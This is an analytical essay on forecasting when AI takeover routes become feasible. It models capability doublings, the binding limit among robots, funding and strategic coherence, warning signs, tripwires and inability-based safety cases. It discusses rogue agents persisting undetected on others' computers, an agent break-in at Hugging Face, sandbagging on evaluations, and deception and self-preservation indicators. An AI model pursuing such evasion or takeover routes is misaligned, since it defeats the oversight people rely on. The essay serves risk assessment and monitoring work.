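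Weak strategy wouldn't stop agents that only have to persist on other people's computers. In an unauthorised deployment inside one company, agents have to stay on course for days or weeks, which they already seem close to managing, and have enough judgement to survive once the company starts looking for them. Evidence from early 2026 suggests that a lack of judgement was the obstacle there, although the company's control of its own computers would make survival hard even for a good strategist.

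Planning against opponents could most plausibly be the last ability to arrive if an AI has to win lasting control by deliberate action against governments and companies with their own AI tools. This ability has improved more slowly than coding, it is hard to practice, and running extra copies of an AI doesn't fix mistakes the copies share. These are reasonable grounds to expect it after the other three parts of coherence. It is much less certain that it will also come after the money to pay a large workforce, or reliable influence over one, because nobody has measured these on a common scale. The claim fails for gradual handover, where no AI system has to outplan anyone.

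Agents that coordinate well but have poor judgment could still attempt a takeover too early. Such an attempt would probably fail, but it could do great damage. Seth Herd thought it only moderately unlikely that such an attempt would alert people in time to prevent the next one.

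## Ask how the limit moves as capabilities grow unevenly

Physical action, funding and strategic coherence improve at different speeds, so a claim that one of them limits a takeover scenario holds only for a certain period. An analyst who says "robots are the limit" should give the date of the evidence and the period the claim covers. A component that is far from its threshold today but improving quickly may reach it before one that is close but improving slowly, and the slower one may then be the limit for years.

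### Count the doublings that remain

If a capability grows at a steady rate, the time until it reaches its threshold is

$$T = n \times d, \qquad n = \log_2\left(\frac{\text{threshold}}{\text{present level}}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of doublings still needed and $d$ is the doubling time. Suppose a route needs planning, funding and robots, with these illustrative figures:

| Component | Doublings needed | Months per doubling | Months to threshold |
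|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| Funding | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| Robots | 3 | 18 | 54 |

Robots have the smallest gap to close, a factor of 8 compared with 64 for planning, but they are the limit because they improve so slowly. Even if planning doubled only every seven months, METR's older estimate for time horizons, it would close its gap in 42 months and robots would still be the limit. Planning would become the limit only if its doubling time exceeded nine months.

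The component furthest below its threshold changes along the way:

| Month | Planning: doublings left | Funding: doublings left | Robots: doublings left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 12 | 3 | 2 | 2.3 |
| 18 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 24 | 0 | 0 | 1.7 |
| 54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Planning is the furthest behind until about month 15, and robots are the furthest behind after that. Faster planning would not bring the outcome closer at any point, so ranking components by how weak they look today would wrongly identify planning as the one that determines the date.

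Errors in thresholds also shift the forecast more for slow components. Setting a threshold too low by a factor of two leaves out one doubling, which takes 4 months for planning and 18 for robots. When TakeOverBench raised its planning threshold from 8 hours to 40, it added 2.3 doublings, or about nine months at the faster pace of one doubling every 4 months. A fivefold error for robots would shift the forecast by three and a half years.

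### Removing one limit exposes the next

If a breakthrough cut the robots' doubling time from 18 months to 6, the robots would arrive 36 months early, in month 18. The route would still not open until month 24, because planning and funding wouldn't be ready before then, so the outcome would come only 30 months sooner. Hiring people to do all the robots' work would also gain 30 months, because removing one bottleneck can't gain more time than the next one allows.

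After that, planning and funding are both limits, so speeding up only one of them saves no time. If planning doubled every seven months instead, removing the need for robots would save only 12 months, and planning alone would be the new limit.

The same arithmetic applies to delaying the scenario. A policy that slowed planning to one doubling every eight months would move its arrival to month 48, which wouldn't delay the route while robots take 54 months. The policy would still add two years if robots arrived much sooner than expected.

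### Steady progress and sudden feasibility

The route in the example is closed in month 53 and open in month 54, although no component has improved suddenly. If the trends lasted that long, planning would by then have doubled 7.5 times since passing its threshold, reaching about 180 times the required level, and funding would be at 32 times its required level. AI systems that gained the last component would therefore far exceed the requirements for all the others.

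An observer who judged the danger by whether complete attempts succeed would see only failures until near the end. Something similar happened when OpenAI's models went from never solving Zero Energy to solving it in every completed run. Because the chance of success rises over a range of skill rather than at a sharp threshold, a takeover scenario would probably become feasible over some months, which is still abrupt compared with the years of progress before it.

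### How uneven growth is today

Among the capabilities that evaluators track regularly, hacking is growing especially fast. AISI measured an 80 percent time horizon of 16 minutes on hacking tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025 AISI estimated that time horizons on these tasks were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months. Two models it tested that spring exceeded both trends. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, from December, the strongest models since February have improved faster still.

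For a component four doublings short of its threshold, the revision to the estimated doubling time between November and February would have moved the arrival date from 32 months away to 19. The February estimate doesn't depend much on which models are included, since leaving out any one of them gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It is less reliable for the newest models, which solve nearly all of AISI's six longest tasks.

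AISI warns that the trend doesn't show when AI will reach a particular capability threshold. The trend gives $d$, but $n$ depends on a threshold that nobody has established.

Growth is uneven even within hacking. Irregular sorts its challenges by difficulty and compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
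| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The doublings rule doesn't apply to the elite challenges, because a score of zero has no doubling time. A component with a score of zero might be one model generation away or ten.

AI models have gained knowledge of biology faster than they have changed laboratory work. Models have far surpassed people with PhDs on AISI's written biology questions, where human experts scored 38 percent. But AISI adds that knowledge alone is far from enough to match the support a PhD researcher gives in the laboratory, and the trial with 153 beginners found at most a modest benefit from AI. CSIS describes a 2026 project in which AI models designed thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Researchers tested nearly 300 and recovered 16 viable viruses. Besides specially trained models, the project needed expert scientists, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory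 screening, which better models don't supply.

For factories, Forethought estimates that computing per dollar doubles about every two years and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less. It estimates that the efficiency of robot technology doubles perhaps every one to four years. Over four years, chips and algorithms together would improve at least 64-fold, and robots between 2-fold and 16-fold. Because the range for robots is so wide, these estimates show little more than the order in which the capabilities would arrive.

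### Why skills that are easy to check improve first

Much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, which needs a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, explains that developers often can't demonstrate the right way to do a task but can check the result, for example by running the software's tests on a patch. Because a program grades only the result, the model can learn to do things that nobody could have shown it.

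*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives a more formal account. Some questions have answers that are hard to find but easy to confirm for anyone with the right information, so training on them gives a clean signal. On other questions, informed judges would still disagree, so no efficient check exists and any reward is noisy.

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, tried to measure how widely this kind of training could apply. They had language models rate 17,951 tasks from a US database of occupations. The 43.9 percent of tasks that require a body scored zero. Each of the others received the average of eight ratings, such as how reliably someone can verify the result and how easily a computer can simulate the setting. On a scale from 0 to 100, computer and mathematical occupations averaged 56.1, installation and maintenance 11.7,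 and construction 7.6.

Two of the results bear on takeover scenarios. Power plant operators scored high because a computer can simulate and check how they monitor and control equipment, although older measures of exposure to AI rank them low. AI systems may therefore learn to run a power station long before they can repair one. Chief executives scored low, which fits METR's finding that judgement lags behind engineering.

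The index is a rough guide. Three different models ranked occupations in nearly the same order, with correlations of about 0.97, but models can share a misconception. The zeros for physical work appear because the method leaves out robotics, so they aren't evidence that robotics will progress slowly. Averaging the eight ratings also lets a task score fairly well even if nobody can verify the result, though verification may be the one condition that training requires.

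Forethought gives more reasons why cognitive work comes before physical work. There is far more recorded data about cognitive work, gathering data on physical tasks is expensive, and purely virtual work avoids the practical difficulties of acting in the real world.

Like trainers, evaluators need a way to score a skill, because they can't track its growth without one. Skills such as persuasion or planning against an opponent may be growing slowly, or they may be growing at a rate nobody can measure. Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear how far progress will carry over to fields where data is limited and performance is hard to assess.

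### What speeds up several components at once

The components also share some causes of improvement. Bengio and colleagues cite forecasts that the computing power used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030, and that training methods will become two to six times more efficient each year. Any skill that improves with general ability would benefit from both trends.

AI systems that do AI research could have a larger effect. AISI's *Technical primer*, published in November 2026, describes a feedback loop in which more capable AI can do more research, which can produce more capable AI. This loop could advance several dangerous capabilities, including offensive hacking and biological misuse, faster than evaluators can measure them.

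The main evidence that this has begun is METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic has said that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already met it, and warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

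Linch (2026) points out in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that progress depends on computing power, data and research work, and that AI assistance directly speeds up only the research work. The easiest ideas also come first, so to double overall progress, AI must have sped up the research work by far more than double. Linch takes this as a sign of how much AI already contributes. It is equally a sign that computing power and data are weak links that keep much of the speedup in research work from reaching overall progress.

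In the worked example, the effect of faster research depends on whether it reaches the robots:

| What becomes twice as fast | Planning | Funding | Robots | Route opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 | 24 | 54 | Month 54 |
| Planning and funding | 12 | 12 | 54 | Month 54 |
| Robots only | 24 | 24 | 27 | Month 27 |
| All three | 12 | 12 | 27 | Month 27 |

If robotics is the limiting capability, AI research that improves only software skills can double how fast those skills grow without changing when a takeover becomes possible. But if Cotra is right that weak AI is holding robots back, the same research would also speed up robotics and halve the wait.

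The loop may also slow down. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes a letter in which AISI told the British prime minister that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". According to a summary of the letter by Inc. Russia, a business outlet, AISI thinks progress could be held back by a shortage of computing power, a lack of new training data, and models' inability to interpret ambiguous results on their own. This last skill is hard to train because it is hard to check. Inc. Russia also notes that many of the figures come from the developers' own measurements.

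### Thresholds move too

A threshold rises when defenders improve and falls when the world becomes easier to take over. If the required level doubles every $D$ months while the capability doubles every $d$ months, the gap closes more slowly:

$$T = \frac{n}{\frac{1}{d} - \frac{1}{D}}$$

Suppose better defences make the level of planning the route requires double every eight months. Planning then takes 48 months instead of 24. Suppose also that robots spread through the economy and factories adapt to them, so that the level of robotics the route requires halves every 36 months. For a falling threshold the minus sign becomes a plus, and robotics takes 36 months instead of 54. The route now opens in month 48 with planning as the limit, although the AI systems have improved at the same rate as before. If the required level of planning rose as fast as the AI systems' planning ability, $D$ would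 equal $d$ and the gap would never close.

Defenders can use the same models as attackers. CSIS reports that AI systems in a US government competition found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software and produced 11 patches. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours rather than days.

But organisations have to act on what the tools find. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports advice from Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre after the Zero Energy result, such as fixing vulnerabilities within hours and taking systems offline if nobody can patch them. He acknowledged that none of this advice was new. He also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, so attacking a typical company may take less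 capability than AISI's test did. Government rules can take even longer to change. According to CSIS, an update to the US framework for screening synthetic DNA orders was due in August 2025 and still unfinished a year later.

Thresholds can also fall when companies automate more jobs or hand more systems to AI agents, even if the AI itself gets no better.

### Do weak links hold, or do capable systems get round them?

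Many disagreements about takeover dates stem from disagreement over whether a large surplus in one capability can make up for a shortage in another. Some people expect the scarcest capability to limit the whole effort, however good the others become. Others expect very capable systems to find a different method, a substitute or a way to improve the weak capability itself.

We can quantify the difference with the substitution formula from economics, measuring planning and robots from the worked example each relative to its threshold and giving them equal weight. Funding is in place from month 24.

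| Elasticity of substitution σ | Route opens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Month 54 |
| 0.3 | Month 46 |
| 0.5 | Month 37 |
| 1 | Month 29 |

When σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use for the economy, planning can make up for at most 0.43 of a doubling in robots, or about eight months. When σ is 1, there is no such ceiling, and robots are no longer the only limit, because an extra doubling of planning brings the date forward as much as an extra doubling of robots. The choice of σ alone therefore moves the date by about two years.

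Evidence from hacking currently supports the view that AI systems will get round obstacles. The Jakarta Post reports that both Astra models carried out original and experimental security research on Zero Energy without help, which AISI had not seen before. But a hacking agent learns within seconds whether an attempt worked and can usually try again, so this is weak evidence about obstacles in a factory or a parliament.

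AI research is a harder test because chips are scarce. If the acceleration that METR measured fades while models keep getting better at research tasks, chips or data are limiting progress. If progress keeps speeding up with the same amount of computing, researchers or their AI systems are finding ways to advance without more chips. Companies are also buying more computing, so an evaluator would have to compare progress per unit of computing.

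For physical work, an evaluator could put successive AI models in control of the same robot and record how many tasks it completes and how long it runs between repairs. If each new model performs much better on the same hardware, cognition was the limit, and robots may arrive sooner than their past growth suggests. If the gains level off while the robot keeps dropping parts and breaking down, the hardware is a limit that better AI hasn't overcome. In the worked example, the robots' doubling time would have to fall from 18 months to under 8 before they stopped being the limit.

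## Use the binding component to choose warning signs

Observers can't follow every AI capability closely, so they should concentrate on the binding component, whose progress would change the forecast. News that AI systems have improved at something they already do well enough is little evidence of how close a takeover scenario is, because such news would appear whether the scenario was two years away or twenty.

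### How much a sign should change the estimate

Suppose an observer thinks there is a probability $p$ that the scenario is near, meaning feasible within two years. A sign appears with probability $a$ if the scenario is near and $b$ if it is not. After seeing the sign, the observer should believe that the scenario is near with probability

$$P = \frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}$$

Suppose robotics is the limiting capability and the prior probability that the scenario is near is 10 percent. A warning sign might be a general-purpose robot that works for months between repairs, with a 60 percent chance of appearing if the scenario is near and a 15 percent chance if it is not. Seeing one raises the estimate to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.135), or 31 percent. A new record on a coding benchmark might have a 95 percent chance of appearing if the scenario is near and a 90 percent chance if it is not, so seeing one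 raises the estimate only to 10.5 percent.

| Sign | If near | If not near | Estimate after seeing it | Estimate after not seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress on the binding component | 60% | 15% | 31% | 5.0% |
| Progress on a sufficient component | 95% | 90% | 10.5% | 5.3% |

If no coding record appeared, the estimate would fall by almost half, because AI progress might have stalled. But the observer thinks the chance of seeing no record is less than one in ten.

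These probabilities are illustrative, and $b$ is the one people most easily forget to estimate. The rapid growth in humanoid robot shipments is a weaker sign than it sounds, because so many of the robots go to entertainment that the growth could easily have happened even if useful robots were decades away.

An observer may also be wrong about which component binds. Suppose the observer is only 70 percent sure that robotics is the limit, and that if it isn't, the robot has a 15 percent chance of appearing in either case. Seeing the robot then raises the estimate to 26 percent instead of 31. Two independent signs, each as strong as the robot would be if robotics were certainly the limit, would raise it to 64 percent. If one new AI model caused both signs, the second would add much less.

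### From a component to a trigger

The observer should watch the binding component, the one likely to bind next, and any routes around them. In the earlier two-route example, that means watching the ability to direct people, then planning, and also robots in case governments block the route that relies on hired people.

The next step is to choose a measure, and one that tracks the binding component itself is preferable to one that tracks AI progress in general. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers agree on shared capability limits, using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other evaluations. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI saw transformative abilities in hacking and mathematics emerge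 once the logarithm of perplexity fell below 0.8. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said it had not been obvious beforehand that these abilities would appear at that level, and that OpenAI may not be testing for the abilities that come next.

Evaluators can therefore use a general measure like perplexity to decide when to retest every component, but not to identify which component has reached its threshold. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Pachocki also acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

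The trigger has to be below the threshold, because evaluators test only at intervals and any response takes time. If evaluators test every $t_1$ months, the response takes $t_2$ months and the capability doubles every $d$ months, then

$$\text{trigger} = \text{threshold} \times 2^{-(t_1 + t_2)/d}$$

If tests run every three months and a response takes nine, a capability that doubles every four months needs a trigger at one eighth of the threshold, and one that doubles every 18 months needs a trigger at 63 percent. If the threshold could be too high by a factor of two, each trigger should be half as high.

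Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies safety and security measures before its models reach the capability levels it considers critical. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) defines two thresholds for autonomous AI research and recommends steps for developers to take before reaching each one.

A trigger is useful only if someone has to act on it and knows what to do. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, noted that the company had not yet specified its responses to the most serious capability level, called Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework again in August 2026, with models approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) required a safety review before a model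 could move from research to internal use, and another before release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

AI developers can't act on every component. Cloud and payment companies control much of the access that AI systems would need to fund themselves, and robot makers and the owners of factories and power stations control much of the access to physical machinery. A plan that names only the AI developer gives these companies no role. InfoCom notes that OpenAI's proposal for common limits also leaves open how anyone would enforce them and what governments would do.

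Finally, evaluators have to repeat the measurements on a schedule and after events that could change the results, such as a new model or a decision to give AI agents control of more systems. Stix and colleagues similarly recommend reassessing restrictions on AI systems at set intervals and whenever the risks change.

### Signs that people have proposed

Cotra and Lee each named signs that would change their forecasts of self-sufficient AI. Cotra would track how many people AI systems need, the quality of robotic hands, and how fast factories make humanoid robots. If general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next few years, she would forecast a later date for the robot route.

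Lee would watch the number and capabilities of humanoid robots, and particularly their cost and how easy they are to repair. He thinks cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks if people redesigned machines to suit them, for example with bigger knobs. Rapid growth in their number would therefore be evidence against his forecast. If robotics advanced quickly but companies bought few humanoids, he would conclude that people still had an essential role. Cotra would count specialised machines too, as long as they reduced the number of people needed.

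RAND's four conditions for extinction also suggest warning signs, some more useful than others. The objective of killing everyone would be hard to observe in a system that hid its aims. Operation without human maintainers is easier to observe but may come too late. Control over physical systems is a better sign because companies and governments can record which machinery AI systems are allowed to operate.

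Another RAND publication, Geist, Meyer and colleagues' *The Ecology of AI Risk* (2026), derives three indicators from ecological models of populations and ecosystems. This approach seems well suited to agents that persist on other people's computers.

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats. It separates indicators (behaviours that could signal a loss of control) from indications (documented cases of those behaviours). The paper proposes seven indicators, including deception, self-preservation and unauthorised acquisition of resources, and reports evidence of all seven. One more laboratory example of deception would now change the estimate very little, since people would expect to see it anyway. Most of the indicators concern what a system tends to do, so they complement tests of the limiting capability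 but can't replace them.

The paper's warning levels run from 0 to 5 and rise as incidents spread from research into ordinary use. The Hugging Face incident is hard to place on this scale because it began in an evaluation, which suggests level 1, but it harmed another company and combined several of the seven behaviours, which suggests level 4.

#### Tripwires and what developers adopted

The Carnegie paper on tripwires, Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), proposes six. An AI model would trip one if it could:

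- advise a non-expert on producing a chemical or biological weapon as well as a human expert could
- raise a moderately resourced state's weapons programme to the level of a team of top experts
- raise such a state's hacking to the level of the best intelligence services
- greatly accelerate the discovery of valuable software vulnerabilities
- make professional persuasion much more cost-effective
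- automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it

Karnofsky, who is married to the president of Anthropic, looked for capabilities that might emerge fairly soon, could cause tens of billions of dollars or more in damage, and would require difficult precautions. He calls the resulting list a sketch.

Karnofsky's list of six tripwires does not include physical action, funding or strategic coherence. He considers AI systems that act through a computer, as a remote worker would, and mentions planning, coordination and evasion of oversight only as possible further tripwires. AI research is the tripwire most relevant to a takeover scenario. He treats it as an early indicator of research ability in other fields and of whether AI systems can carry out complex projects together. If a model reached the AI research tripwire, evaluators would have to shorten their estimated doubling times for any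 component that AI research could improve.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities, which are the subjects of five of Karnofsky's six tripwires. OpenAI handles persuasion outside the framework, partly by restricting the use of its products for political campaigning. The framework lists long-range autonomy and autonomous replication as research areas, for which OpenAI is still developing threat models and tests. These two areas are the closest the framework comes to strategic coherence and sustained funding, the capabilities most likely to limit a takeover. The framework's thresholds and required responses therefore still largely exclude those capabilities.

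### Inferring safety from a missing capability

An inability argument holds that a model is safe with respect to a scenario because it lacks a capability the scenario needs. According to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), developers were relying mainly on such arguments to suggest that their systems could not cause catastrophic harm.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, published a template for making the argument about hacking. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Their template starts from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks it into more specific claims until tests can support them:

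1. List the ways in which the model could help somebody cause harm, and examine at least the easiest ones, which need the least sophisticated capabilities. If the model can't help with those, it probably can't help with harder ones.
2. For each one, choose safe tasks that a model would have to do well if it had the dangerous capability, and set a score that separates a novice from somebody with more skill.
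3. Show that the model stays below that score even when evaluators give it good tools and prompts.

Each step also depends on the claim that nothing important is missing, and the template lists reasons why each part might fail. Goemans and colleagues say that tests can't cover entirely new kinds of attack, so the developer also has to monitor for them, revise the safety case and be ready to withdraw the model.

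#### When the argument holds

A missing capability rules out takeover only if every route to takeover requires it. A model's inability to operate robots doesn't make it safe if it could direct people instead. *Safety Cases* (2024) adds that the model must fail the tests even after fine-tuning, which is extra training on examples of the task, and must remain unable to do the tasks as people modify it during deployment. The people who design the tests must also be about as good at finding harmful strategies as the users and the AI systems.

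Suppose a developer is 90 percent sure of each of three claims: that the capability is necessary on every route, that the test is accurate, and that the weakness will last. If these judgements are independent, the argument has only a 73 percent chance of holding. Goemans and colleagues treat their claims as either true or false, and suggest assigning probabilities to them in future work.

A second missing capability would make the argument stronger, but only if the same mistake can't undermine both tests. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, could undermine both. Goemans and colleagues thought in 2024 that models at the time were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging, and that it mattered less when the concern was human misuse. A takeover analysis assumes that the system might try to mislead its evaluators, so it needs evidence against sandbagging.

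#### Margin and expiry

The argument needs a margin because a model can become more capable after testing, when people find better tools or prompts for it. Suppose such improvements could double its effective level, the test could understate that level by a factor of two, and the threshold could be too high by another factor of two. The model should then score below an eighth of the threshold. If the capability doubles every four months across model generations, the argument would stop working about a year before the developer's models reached the threshold. A developer that publishes a model's weights needs a larger margin, since nobody can withdraw every copy.

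OpenAI's experience shows how quickly such an argument can stop holding. In August 2026, OpenAI said that, based on expert assessments and evaluations from the previous few days, it could no longer rule out critical hacking capabilities in its Astra model. By 1 September, its *Path to Astra* had designated the model Critical, meaning that with the right tools and access it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance.

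Developers then have to argue that safeguards will prevent a capable model from causing harm. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted this change and warned that the stakes would be higher by then. OpenAI now relies on isolation, monitoring and evidence that models are aligned, and has introduced safety cases. It also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because meeting its safety standards required more time.

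### Objections to watching one capability

Stix and colleagues mainly object that a combination of capabilities could lead to loss of control, while developers usually set a separate threshold for each capability. Suppose a takeover route becomes feasible when an AI system's planning score multiplied by its influence score reaches 2,500. A developer might set both thresholds at 100, because a system scoring 100 on one and 25 on the other would succeed. But a system scoring 50 on both would also succeed, without crossing either threshold. Stix and colleagues find no consensus on how to account for such combinations.

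This is a good reason to test whole routes as well as components, and to lower the triggers when several components improve together. The binding component still matters, though. If a system scored 50 on planning and 5 on influence, its influence would have to rise tenfold for the route to open, unless its planning also improved.

A sign may also come too late. For example, a sign might have a 20 percent chance of appearing in time if the scenario is near and a 1 percent chance if it is not. Seeing it would raise the estimated probability that the scenario is near from 10 to 69 percent, but not seeing it would lower that estimate only to 8 percent. A successful takeover attempt in a realistic simulation might be a sign of this kind. Because a scenario can become feasible abruptly, an observer also needs earlier, less decisive signs and has to accept some false alarms. Cotra similarly expects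 self-sufficient AI to be a late milestone and thinks weaker ones, such as those based on the number of people AI systems still need, will be more useful for policy.

Publishing a measure can make it less reliable. Developers may train models on similar tasks, which can raise scores without improving the underlying capability as much. If a capability is easy to check, publishing the test may even help developers improve it. On the other hand, Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks that the model does badly, which would understate its capability. A limit on perplexity might encourage developers to seek gains through reasoning techniques, which perplexity doesn't capture. Keeping test tasks private helps, as does using measures that nobody can raise by training a model, such as the number of people working in power stations.

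AI agents' access to other systems can change while the models stay the same. Testing only the models would miss, for example, the software update to existing robots that RAND warns about, so a monitoring plan needs a separate record of which systems AI agents can reach and what they may do there. Stix and colleagues identify critical infrastructure, the military and AI research as places where a malfunction could have especially severe consequences. A decision to give AI agents more authority in these areas should prompt a review even if capability scores have not changed.

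### Signs for the three candidate components

The triggers here are illustrative and assume that the outcome is lasting AI control while people still do essential work.

If the threshold for physical action is again one thousand people, the number halves every nine months, and governments and companies get five years to prepare, the trigger is about 100,000 people. A first count could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so one million is a safer trigger.

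For funding, agents' success rate on freelance projects has recently been rising at a rate of roughly one doubling every four months. If evaluators tested monthly, and cloud and payment companies needed three months to tighten their checks, the total delay would be up to four months, or one doubling, so the trigger would be half of break-even. The measure should include the cost of finding customers and any human help.

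Strategic coherence against opponents has no reliable growth rate, so the trigger should be the first clear success in a simulation. The latest reading, from METR's early 2026 assessment, is probably already out of date, so it is the most urgent one to update.

| Component | Measure | Latest reading | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical action | Number of people needed to keep AI systems running | No count; Cotra guesses tens of millions (2026) | A credible count below one million |
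| Sustained funding | Agents' income from real customers as a share of their full costs | No full-cost figure; clients would accept 15.8% of freelance projects from the best model (Center for AI Safety, July 2026) | Half of full costs over a three-month trial |
| Strategic coherence | How long a simulated unauthorised deployment survives skilled defenders who are looking for it | No such score; METR judged that agents could plausibly start small deployments but not make them highly robust (February to March 2026) | One run in ten survives for a week |
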